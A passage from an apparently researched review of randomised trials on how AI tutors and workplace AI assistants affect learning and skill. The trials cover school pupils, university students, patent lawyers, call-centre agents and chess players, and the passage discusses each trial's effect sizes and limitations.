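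The students with hints solved more than twice as many practice problems as the students without AI, but they did no better in the exam. The hints seem only to have prevented the loss. Both chatbots would have looked successful from practice scores alone. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, even if they were high achievers.

Both chatbots used the same model, so the difference in exam scores must come from how the researchers set them up. But the hint version withheld answers and supplied the teachers' guidance, and the trial did not test these features separately. The trial covered only four sessions, much less than a school year, and GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. A current chatbot would make it easier for students to hand over the work, but might also explain it better.

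### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in which pupils learned more with AI. Google and the education organisation Fab AI worked with 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone and randomly chose half of the 48 participating classes to use Gemini. For eight weeks in late 2025, these classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their mathematics lessons. The feature leads a student through a problem with questions. The other classes had their usual lessons.

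In the AI lessons, teachers set the goal, wrote the first prompts and put pupils in pairs. One pupil typed while the other took notes and helped to think through the questions. Teachers led a class discussion at the end. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and many taught classes in both.

An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The Gemini classes finished 0.26 SD ahead, although the result is compatible with a lead of anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google equates the eight-week gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of normal progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year.

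Pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited most. The gain grew by about 0.2 SD for each SD that a pupil had scored above the average before the trial. This implies a gain of about 0.45 SD for a pupil one SD above the average and about 0.06 SD for a pupil one SD below it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, gains also tended to be larger among undergraduates with higher grades or admission-test scores.

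Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted answers accounted for only 5% of messages. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%. Another Gemini model did the classification, so these figures depend on Google's AI assessing a Google product.

In the trial, classes with Gemini also had tablets or computers, paired work and a set lesson plan, none of which the comparison classes had to use. Some of the gain may therefore come from the new kind of lesson rather than from the AI. Google itself describes the teachers' contribution as essential.

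### An AI tutor that pupils rarely used

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. All were behind in mathematics when they entered the study and had remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In randomly chosen grades, pupils spent these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of exercises and videos, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included different practice software but no AI tutor.

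The pupils with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 SD a year more than the others. In the second year, when they practised more, the difference was 0.08 SD. Some pupils left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved, so Oreopoulos and Low also estimated the effect of attending for the whole second year, which was 0.14 SD. Khan focuses on the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He founded the organisation, though it did not design or run the trial.

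Even that gain could come entirely from the exercises rather than the AI. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD for each hour of practice, which is within the 0.005 to 0.009 SD an hour that earlier researchers had estimated for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

Pupils' message records help explain why. In the second year, 96% of pupils wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil did so on only a third of the days she practised, and she asked for help after 17% of her mistakes. About 39% of all messages were bare answers to the tutor's questions, and another 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts. Only about 15% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One pupil asked for the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question that was already wrong.

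In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but the researchers detected no change in how often pupils used it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in elementary schools that set aside time for the tutor. Of the children who worked alone, nearly half never opened it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. With adult helpers, use rose by one to four minutes a week, but the children's achievement did not improve.

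AI can teach well when people use it. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students randomly assigned to an AI tutor or a human one made equivalent gains on the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. The Tennessee trial shows that merely offering an AI tutor in school may have little effect, but it is weak evidence about what a pupil would learn by using one properly.

### Opposite results at universities

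Two trials that appeared in autumn 2026 reached opposite conclusions about university students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI tutoring built into university courses, in which students with the AI did worse.

A month later, in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) reported a gain in learning, which they contrast with the negative result of the earlier trial. Two of them had also worked on the Turkish trial. They asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes in statistics, data analysis and other applied subjects, then randomly chose which classes would use the tools at once and which would wait a term. Fifty-five classes and 7,200 students took part.

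Some of the instructors built AI coaches that asked questions, others built AI tutors for exam practice, and others had students interview AI characters from a business case. Most required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer.

Li and colleagues used exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. They compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes. For example, if the average score rises from 70 to 76 in a class with AI and from 70 to 72 in a class without it, the estimated effect of the AI is 4 points, because the score would probably have risen by 2 points anyway.

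The gain was 0.32 SD when calculated from individual scores, but that leaves out students in the AI classes who did not agree to share their data, about a fifth of the average class. The gain was 0.26 SD when calculated from class averages, which include everyone. This second estimate is safer but still imprecise, since anything from 0.02 to 0.51 SD fits the data.

Students in the comparison classes could still use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the trial measured what a well-planned tool adds to the AI use students already choose, not the effect of using AI compared with having none. The instructors had also volunteered, and may have been more enthusiastic about AI than most of their colleagues.

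Li and colleagues think their students gained because instructors who knew the class designed the tools, whereas researchers in other trials imposed one tool on everyone. That is plausible, but they did not test it, because none of their classes used a standard tool.

Li and colleagues also used supervised exams, which are much better evidence of what students can do alone than final grades are. A final grade may combine exams with homework, attendance and participation. Students who do less of the coursework can get a lower grade even if they learn as much, and AI help with homework can raise a grade even if students learn nothing from it.

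Two smaller studies also found no harm. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) taught two physics lessons to 194 Harvard undergraduates. Each student had one lesson in class, with problems and discussion, and the other with an AI tutor the researchers had built for the course. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, as measured by a test straight afterwards. The result is impressive because the class was well taught, but two lessons are closer to a single session than to months of use.

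The other study lasted a whole semester. According to UMass Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas encouraged one class of 29 students to use AI, with guidance, and banned it in a parallel class of 28. He and his co-authors found no measurable effect on exam scores or grades, although the students with AI were more satisfied. With so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss.

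### Comparing the trials

| Trial | Learners | Length | What the AI did | Final measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | High school students in Turkey | Four sessions | Gave answers | Exam without AI | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | The same school | Four sessions | Gave hints | Exam without AI | No difference |
| Google | Pupils aged 13 and over in Sierra Leone | Eight weeks | Asked guiding questions in teacher-led lessons | Test by an outside firm | +0.26 SD |
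| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils behind in mathematics in Tennessee | Two school years | Asked guiding questions, when pupils used it | School district's test | +0.06 SD a year |
| Jing Liu and colleagues | University students | One course | Tutored students within the course | Student performance | Negative |
| Li and colleagues | Students at 19 universities | One term | Varied by instructor | Exam without AI | +0.26 SD |

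Later research only partly supports the obvious lesson from the study in Turkey, that a chatbot for students should withhold answers. A November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 US college students. Those who immediately received the right answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot first gave encouragement and hints. This fits the research on worked examples. In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues studied 241 pupils and found that they learned no more from a chatbot with extra prompts about learning strategies than from standard ChatGPT.

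It may matter more whether students have to think before or after they see the answer. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a trial with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in the same Tennessee district, who practised mathematics on a computer with or without AI help. Walker and colleagues report that the AI produced a significant gain on the practised material only among pupils who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, which they could not do by reading one explanation.

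The AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both asked questions instead of giving answers, so the clearest difference between the two cases is supervision. In Sierra Leone, working with the AI was the lesson, and pupils averaged about 15 hours of it in eight weeks. In Tennessee, the tutor was an optional extra during about half an hour of practice a week. The comparison groups also differed. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, while pupils in Tennessee already had small remedial groups and often other software, which left less room for AI to improve on what they had.

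Unsupervised use outside a trial is harder to study. Walker and colleagues describe one such study by Rismanchian and colleagues, who analyzed a mathematics website that schools and colleges use in the United States. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on practice problems in text, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. Nobody assigned these students to use AI or recorded whether they did, but the loss appeared on the problems that were easiest to give to a chatbot, as one would expect if delegation reduces learning.

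### How little the research covers

The Stanford researchers' collection on AI in education held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026. They judged that only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in their previous review in March. The rest include surveys and descriptions that never tried to measure an effect, but 52 papers are still few to cover every age, subject and type of tool. Of the 28 new papers on students' use of AI, only five were set in US schools, and most of the rest studied university students.

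Walker and colleagues conclude that AI seems better for learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. They found no evidence on whether gains last. When researchers retested students, they did so between three days and a week later.

The Tennessee trial ran long enough to look for lasting effects, but the results were inconclusive. Pupils who had used Khanmigo in the first year were no further ahead the following autumn. However, their first-year gain had been only 0.02 SD, and Oreopoulos and Low note that they could not have detected any remainder of so small an effect. No trial here shows whether a loss like the one in Turkey fades or grows.

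Schools have to decide how students may use AI before that evidence arrives. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54% of US middle and high school students said they used AI for school. Education Week reported that, in September 2026, New York City banned students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students.

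### From pupils to people starting a career

School trials are relevant to careers because students will later need some of what they learn at school. A student who pasted her algebra homework into a chatbot may start an engineering degree without the algebra that her courses assume. The Turkish results make this a reasonable worry, though nobody has followed such students into a profession.

People who are learning something difficult may seldom use the AI help they are given. In Tennessee, a tutor that was free and one click away changed little because pupils seldom used it. The same might happen at a firm that buys an AI tutor for its new staff.

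But a trainee differs from these pupils in ways that could make AI more or less harmful to her. She has usually chosen her field, so she may be more curious about it than a 12-year-old in a remedial class. She also knows more, which would help if the pattern in Sierra Leone holds for adults. However, her employer pays for finished work and may never test her without AI, while a school exists to teach and sets exams that show whether pupils can work alone. She also has deadlines, and often nobody plans her tasks so that she learns from them.

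Most of the trials were in mathematics or other technical subjects, where a question usually has a right answer that a teacher can mark. A young manager or lawyer has to learn judgment, often from cases with no agreed answer. None of the trials measured whether AI helps or hinders that kind of learning.

The classes that Li and colleagues studied are the closest to professional training, because they taught forecasting, data analysis and similar subjects that people use at work. The students learned more with AI, but they had an instructor who had planned its use and an exam at the end, while new employees using a chatbot at work usually have neither.

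## Whether beginners at work gain less than experts

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed patent lawyers for three months to find out whether using AI at work makes people better at their jobs without it. Those with AI wrote better drafts, and the junior lawyers improved most. But when everyone worked without AI, only the senior lawyers who had been using it did better than their colleagues. Very few junior lawyers took that last test, and a much larger study of call-centre agents found more encouraging results about how much people retain when they work without AI.

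### What patent lawyers do

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time. According to *AutoSpec* (2025), a patent application consists of claims, which define what the patent covers, and a specification, which describes the invention.

The claims are hard to write because a single word can change what the patent is worth. Suppose someone invents a folding chair with a new kind of hinge, and the claim says the hinge must be aluminium. A competitor can then sell the same chair with a steel hinge. Patent lawyers call words such as "must" and "essential" patent profanity, and look for them when they check each other's drafts.

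IPWatchdog's *AI Won't Replace Patent Lawyers* (2026) describes how junior patent lawyers have traditionally learned by searching for earlier inventions, drafting claims and watching senior lawyers revise their work. When an AI tool writes the first draft, juniors lose part of that training.

### Three months with an AI drafting tool

David Autor is an economist at MIT, and his six co-authors work for Google. They invited 24 law firms that regularly handle patents for Google, and 11 US firms took part. The researchers randomly gave 90 of the 133 lawyers an AI writing tool and withheld it from the other 43 until the trial ended. PyTorchKR's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the trial, describes the tool as an unreleased Google product called InFlow that could rewrite or add passages, comment on a draft as an editor or an expert might, and look for inconsistencies.

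The lawyers did three test tasks.

| When | Task | Who could use AI | Finished, AI group | Finished, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Draft part of a patent application | AI group | 70 | 35 |
| Day 90 | Draft part of a harder application | AI group | 67 | 31 |
| Day 90 | Review a draft full of errors | Nobody | 62 | 29 |

For the drafting tasks, the lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings for a product. For the review, they received an AI-written draft with many mistakes of substance and style. They had to redline it (correct it line by line) and list its strengths and weaknesses.

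Six attorneys from a separate firm graded the work. Two of them scored each piece without knowing whether its author had used AI. They judged whether the patent would hold up in court, whether it was accurate, complete and clear, and whether its claims were usefully broad. The two graders often disagreed, with PyTorchKR reporting a correlation of 0.47 to 0.59 between their scores. This makes a real effect harder to detect, but it doesn't favour either group.

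The lawyers with AI wrote drafts that were 0.34 SD better on day 10 and 0.38 SD better on day 90. The gains were larger among juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience). On the review without AI, seniors who had used the tool scored 0.45 SD higher than seniors who had not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average senior who had used it outscored about 67% of those who had not. Juniors who had used the tool did no better on average than other juniors. Their scores were also more spread out, with more strong scores and more low ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*

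### Equal performance and unequal skill

Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", meaning that it narrows the gap between the work of juniors and seniors but widens the gap between their abilities. In his view, only lawyers who already had a mental model of the job could use the tool to improve their own skill.

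AI could narrow the gap between juniors and seniors in the work it assists while widening the gap in their unaided work. Suppose, as an invented example, seniors normally score 1 SD higher than juniors at both drafting and reviewing. AI improves the juniors' drafts by 0.5 SD and the seniors' by 0.3 SD, so the gap in drafting shrinks to 0.8 SD. If three months with AI also improve the seniors' unaided reviews by 0.45 SD and leave the juniors' unchanged, the gap in reviewing grows to 1.45 SD. A partner who saw only the drafts would think the juniors were catching up.

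Skill at reviewing may soon matter more than skill at drafting. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former company lawyers from Google and Meta told a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI. Both companies develop AI, so they have an interest in this claim. But if the lawyers are right, firms will need fewer people to write first drafts and will still need people who can find what is wrong with them, a skill in which the juniors showed no gain.

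### How much the trial can show about juniors

Only 24 juniors completed the review, 17 from the AI group and seven from the other. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of about 1, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 0.9 SD in either direction with groups this small. A result close to zero is therefore compatible with the juniors having gained as much as the seniors did, or having lost that much. To detect an effect of 0.45 SD reliably, the researchers would have needed nearly 80 juniors in each group.

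The result for seniors is firmer but still imprecise. It compares 45 seniors who had used AI with 22 who had not, which by the same calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 SD either way, although adjusting for differences between firms may narrow it. Autor's conclusion also requires the effects on the two groups to differ, and that difference is less certain than either effect alone, so finding a gain in only one group is not enough to support it.

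The wider spread among juniors is suggestive for the same reason. If it is real, some juniors may have learned a great deal from the tool while others relied on it instead of thinking, and these effects cancelled out in the average. But seven people are too few to estimate reliably how much juniors' scores normally vary, and a group of 17 will usually have a higher top score and a lower bottom score than a group of seven.

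The researchers had hoped for a larger trial. Their registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, allowed for up to 350 participants. According to the registration, the AI group was twice the size of the other partly because Google wanted to win users for the product. This left fewer lawyers for comparison. The public record mentions junior and expert lawyers but doesn't include the cutoff between them. According to PyTorchKR, the seven-year cutoff follows an industry convention that Google's own lawyers recommended. With so few juniors, moving the cutoff by a year or two could change the result.

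About a third of the 133 lawyers dropped out, leaving 91. Dropout rates were similar in the two groups, at 31% with AI and 33% without, which makes serious bias less likely.

Google built the tool, ran the study, paid its direct costs and is a client of the participating firms. Its involvement is a good reason to look closely at the gains in drafting, but a weaker reason to doubt the result for juniors, since a company selling AI has little to gain from showing that beginners learn nothing extra from it. The graders worked for an independent firm and did not know who had used the tool.

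Even taken at face value, the result is not evidence of never-skilling. Juniors who had used AI for three months wrote better drafts with it, and without it they reviewed about as well as juniors who had never had it. A law firm could reasonably find that reassuring. But as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, a three-month trial can't settle the concern, which is about what happens over the seven years it takes to become a senior.

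The trial tested whether people who had drafted with AI could review, not whether they could still draft alone. Reviewing is closer to what senior lawyers do every day. A senior who uses AI to write a draft then has to check it, so she gets extra practice at something she already does well. A junior may accept the same draft because she sees nothing wrong with it. In that case, only the senior has practised reviewing, even though both have used the tool for the same number of hours. This would explain the results, though the researchers did not vary how the lawyers used the tool.

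### What call-centre agents kept when the AI failed

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which the professor cites in the Brookings essay, is a much larger study. It covers 5,172 customer service agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from small American businesses about accounting and payroll software. Their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, change or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations labeled to show which came from the best agents.

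The AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average and by 36% among the least skilled fifth. The most skilled fifth became slightly worse on some measures of quality. Agents with two months' experience who had AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this learning, because an agent who copies a good suggestion looks the same in these figures as one who has learned what to say.

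The researchers used outages, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, to test whether agents had learned from the assistant or were only copying its suggestions. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer accidentally crashed the assistant while testing how much traffic it could handle, and almost every chat went without suggestions. If agents had only been copying, they should have gone back to their old speed during outages.

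After three months with the assistant, agents worked faster during outages than they had before they got it, but after only one month they were not much faster. The improvement was concentrated among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions were no faster in outages, even after months of access. They had gained months of ordinary experience too, so experience alone is unlikely to explain why the others improved. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been keener to learn.

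This is evidence that people can pick up a skill from AI at work without anyone planning it, but the estimates are noisy and some are implausibly large. Chats during outages were 15% to 25% shorter than before the assistant arrived, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. Agents are unlikely to be faster without the assistant than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different in some other way. The researchers could also measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

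The outage figures also don't show who learned most, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the agents by how closely they followed the suggestions, not by experience. The large gains for novices were measured while the assistant was on. Nobody has shown that novices also kept more during outages, though that would be natural to expect since they had more to learn.

### Consultants who lost their new abilities

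Emma Wiles and colleagues studied management consultants who used AI to do data-science tasks outside their training. The AI let them do work they could not have done alone, but they lost these new abilities when they no longer had it. The researchers compare AI to an exoskeleton, a powered frame that lets its wearer lift heavy loads but leaves her no stronger when she takes it off.

These consultants were capable and experienced, but they were beginners at data science. Their experience advising companies did not enable them to do on their own what they could do with AI. If prior knowledge determines who learns from AI, it has to be knowledge of the task itself.

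### Why the results differ

| | Patent lawyers | Call-centre agents | Consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI supplied | Passages, rewrites and comments | Suggested replies | Help with data-science tasks |
| Test without AI | Review of a faulty draft | Ordinary chats during outages | Data science without the tool |
| Measure | Quality, graded by attorneys | Length of the chat | Ability to do the task |
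| Who was better without AI afterwards | Seniors, but not juniors on average | Agents who had followed the suggestions | Nobody, on average |

Call-centre agents get many chances to learn the same thing. Questions about payroll, taxes and account access made up half of all chats. Agents handled about 2.4 chats an hour before they had the assistant, so a full-time agent would handle more than 1,000 in three months. An agent who sees a good answer to the same question every day will probably remember it. A patent lawyer writes far fewer applications in that time, and each describes a different invention. The consultants had even less repetition, because the tasks were new to them.

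An agent can also see most of what makes a suggested reply good, just as readers can with a cover letter. If the assistant suggests asking which version of the software a customer has, the agent can ask the next customer the same question without help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that less skilled agents began to write more like the best ones after they got the assistant. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that increase will be copied text, but it still shows how much good phrasing the agents saw.

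Patent lawyers usually don't explain their choice of words in the text itself. A well-drafted claim about a folding chair would say "a hinge" without naming the metal. A senior lawyer notices that omission and knows which competitor it is meant to stop, while a junior may see only a short description of a chair.

The speed of feedback differs just as much. The agent finds out within minutes whether her reply helped, but a lawyer may not learn that a patent claim was too narrow until a competitor gets around it years later. Until then, the lawyer depends on a senior colleague to tell her whether the claim is sound.

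The tests also measured different things. An agent can shorten a chat by remembering a useful phrase or the right question to ask. The junior lawyers had to find errors that nobody had pointed out, in a document they had never seen. The agents' gains might have been smaller on a test that graded how well they diagnosed an unfamiliar problem. The junior lawyers might have shown some learning if they had been asked to write a routine passage without AI.

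### Does prior knowledge decide who learns?

Autor's explanation fits some of the evidence from education. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most from lessons with AI. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the weakest quarter of undergraduates gained almost nothing.

Other results don't fit. Shen and Tamkin's engineers all knew Python, and many had programmed for years, yet those with AI learned less about the new library at every level of experience. Law students, who are still beginners, have learned from AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses an experiment in which some students used AI to draw together the rules from legal materials. When they later had to apply the rules without AI, these students did better than the others, apparently because the tool had helped them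 understand the rules.

In research on the expertise reversal effect, beginners gained more than experts from studying a complete solution, which is the opposite of what Autor found. But those solutions set out every step, and most of the tasks had a single method to learn, whereas a finished patent claim leaves out the steps. The law students may have been more like the learners in that research, because they used AI to organise rules that they then had to apply.

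The most likely explanation is that beginners need to be given the reasons that experts can work out for themselves. Beginners can learn from an AI's answer when it includes its reasoning or when the method is plain from the result. Otherwise, learning from it depends more on what a person already knows. This would explain why junior lawyers got little from finished drafts while agents learned from suggested replies, but no experiment has yet given juniors and seniors the same drafts with and without an explanation.

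There are also simpler explanations for the seniors' gain. They may have had more control over which work they did with the tool, or spent more of the three months reviewing other people's drafts. A firm could check whether its own juniors are learning by having them explain the reasoning behind a draft, or review a prepared example before they consult the assistant, as Nordqvist suggests. Either exercise would also give them some of the practice they miss when the AI writes the first draft.

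## Whether people choose the uses of AI that teach

If AI harms learning mainly when people delegate to it, its effect on beginners depends on how they choose to use it. Survey results conflict. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), about 66% of 330 students said they would want hints from a tutor when stuck, and only 3% said they would want the answer. But *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and engineering in which 46% used AI as a shortcut to answers. Most people in Grace Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment also mainly asked for answers.

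Students may sincerely want hints and still take the answer when they are tired or in a hurry, so studies that record what people do are more informative than surveys.

### Why comparing users proves little

People who delegate to AI and people who ask it for explanations may differ from the start, so comparisons between them, like the one among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, are open to selection bias.

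Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, recorded how 885 students in a programming course did three short tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant gave explanations, but it showed code only if the student pressed a button labelled "See Solution". Half the students pressed it at least once, and 14% pressed it on all three tasks. Students who pressed it on all three averaged 66 in the course's supervised exams, while those who never pressed it averaged 73.

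That gap probably arose because weaker students pressed the button more often. The button itself can hardly have caused it, since it was available in only one of the weekly labs, in the ninth week of a 12-week course, when students had probably already taken at least one of the three exams.

Selection can also make AI look better than it is. Riedl and Bogert analysed data on 52,000 online chess players in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* and found that stronger players asked for AI feedback more often. A simple comparison would therefore favour the players who used AI even if it had taught them nothing. Riedl and Bogert also found that players asked for feedback far more often after successes than after failures, even though feedback on failures improved their later play and feedback on successes made it worse.

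Researchers can adjust for earlier grades, but not for everything that makes one student more curious or anxious than another. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports evidence from both assigned access and voluntary use in one course on mathematical proof. Students assigned to get two AI tools earlier earned higher homework scores than the others, but did not differ significantly from them on the next exam, which they took without AI. Later, when students could use the tools as they liked, those who used the chatbot more got lower exam scores. Less confident students also used it more, so the lower scores may partly reflect which students chose to rely on it.

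*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this difficulty by comparing types of mathematics problem instead of types of student. In this study, described earlier, students did worse on problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot. It uses ten years of records and 3.2 million learning interactions, so it captures ordinary habits that an experiment might disturb.

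### Showing people how they use AI

Researchers can also try to change people's habits and see whether they learn more. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (August 2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more without AI. They randomly assigned people to five groups. One had no AI, and the other four had an assistant that gave guidance by default and the complete answer only on request.

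After each problem, two of these groups got feedback on how they had used AI. It described how much of the work they had handed over, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for in their own understanding. Psychologists call this metacognitive feedback because it is about how people monitor and direct their own thinking. Two groups, one of which also got the feedback, earned points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had used no AI or only asked for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

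| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Practice problems solved | Test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Access to AI did no significant harm, but the estimate is so imprecise that the three-point gap between the top two rows is compatible with the six-point loss that Grace Liu and colleagues found in their larger fractions experiment. The assistant's design may also have helped. People had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, which may be why fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. No group had a chatbot that volunteered answers, so the trial did not test this explanation.

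Averaged across the groups, people who got feedback solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60% for AI users who did not, a difference of about a third of a question on a six-question test. Maier and colleagues had predicted an improvement and tested only for one. The more common test, which also allows for harm, would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. People with feedback also did only about as well as people who had never had AI, so the feedback may only have prevented a small loss from using AI.

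The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of taking answers. About as many people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it. But after taking one answer, people without feedback took the next one too 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

The points had no significant effect on taking answers or on test scores. People who could earn them used the assistant less, but when they used it, they still mostly asked for complete answers. They may have avoided useful help as well as harmful help, even though asking for guidance carried no penalty. Real money might have had a different effect.

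Across all the groups with AI, people who took more answers from it did worse on the test. They were also less confident about fractions and tended to enjoy hard thinking less, so they would probably have done somewhat worse anyway. Even if taking answers caused the whole difference in scores, the drop in answer-taking would explain only about half of the estimated benefit of feedback. The rest may be chance, or the feedback may have made people pay more attention in general.

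### Working alone before asking

People can ask for help often and still do much of the thinking. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 American graduates solved puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then with or without help for 20 minutes, and then alone again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object.

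Each solved puzzle earned one point, and each request for help lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. People with the smaller deduction asked for help 6.7 times on average, against 3.3 times for people with the larger one. By the last phase, people who had never had the help button had improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, those with the larger deduction by 1.66 and those with the smaller deduction by 1.32. This pattern would be expected if easy help reduces practice, but it is weak evidence. With so few people, the difference in requests could fairly easily be due to chance, and so could the difference in improvement between the smaller-deduction group and the group without the button.

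Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on each puzzle people spent working alone before asking for help. People who worked alone for longer improved more, even after accounting for initial ability. Each extra minute alone, out of 20, was associated with answers 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. The number of requests did not predict improvement. Someone who works for three minutes and then asks for two positions may therefore learn more than someone who asks for one position immediately.

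This is evidence that trying first helps people learn, but people chose how long to try. Those who gave up quickly may have learned little because they disliked the puzzles. About 40% of the people who had the button never pressed it, so not everyone takes easy help.

### Help on demand in chess

Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD ran a much longer trial with Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, who had also worked on the Turkish school trial. They recruited 216 chess club members. All had trained for at least a year, according to Glessmer (2026) in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*. The players practised for 12 weeks against a program set to their level.

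The project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, describes the two versions of the program, which the researchers assigned at random. Both alerted players when a position contained an especially good move, without showing it, and explained the move afterwards if they missed it. One also had a button that showed the best move at any time.

Poulidis writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. The players with the button did better in training games but worse when they had to play without help. They went from about five requests a game in the first week to 11 in the last. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, the gap in skill remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks later.

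The players understood that using the button could hold back their learning. One told the researchers that it "won't win me games against humans later on". When asked which training they would choose in future, 40% of those who had the button chose no tips at all. The button did less harm to the learning of players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial, but it harmed stronger players as much as weaker ones.

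Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that pressing it made success less satisfying. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this would reduce a 64% gain to about 49%. The rest of the drop, to 30%, would have to come from learning less in each game. Poulidis reports that the loss came from requests for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Players chose when to ask, so that finding is less certain than the overall gap.

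The trial had no randomly chosen group without AI. Both groups improved more than club members who did not take part, so the button probably made a useful program less useful rather than making anyone worse at chess. The result is still a reason to be cautious about using chess and Go as a precedent, because these players used the button more and more even though they wanted to improve and knew they would have to play human opponents without its help.

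Free access does not always have this effect. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook for a test they would take without AI. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than students with only the textbook. Students who got the tutor after ten minutes of reading alone scored only 0.13 SD higher than the textbook group, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that the delay would help. The difference between the two AI groups was not quite statistically significant, so the trial is better evidence that the delay did not help much than that it did harm.

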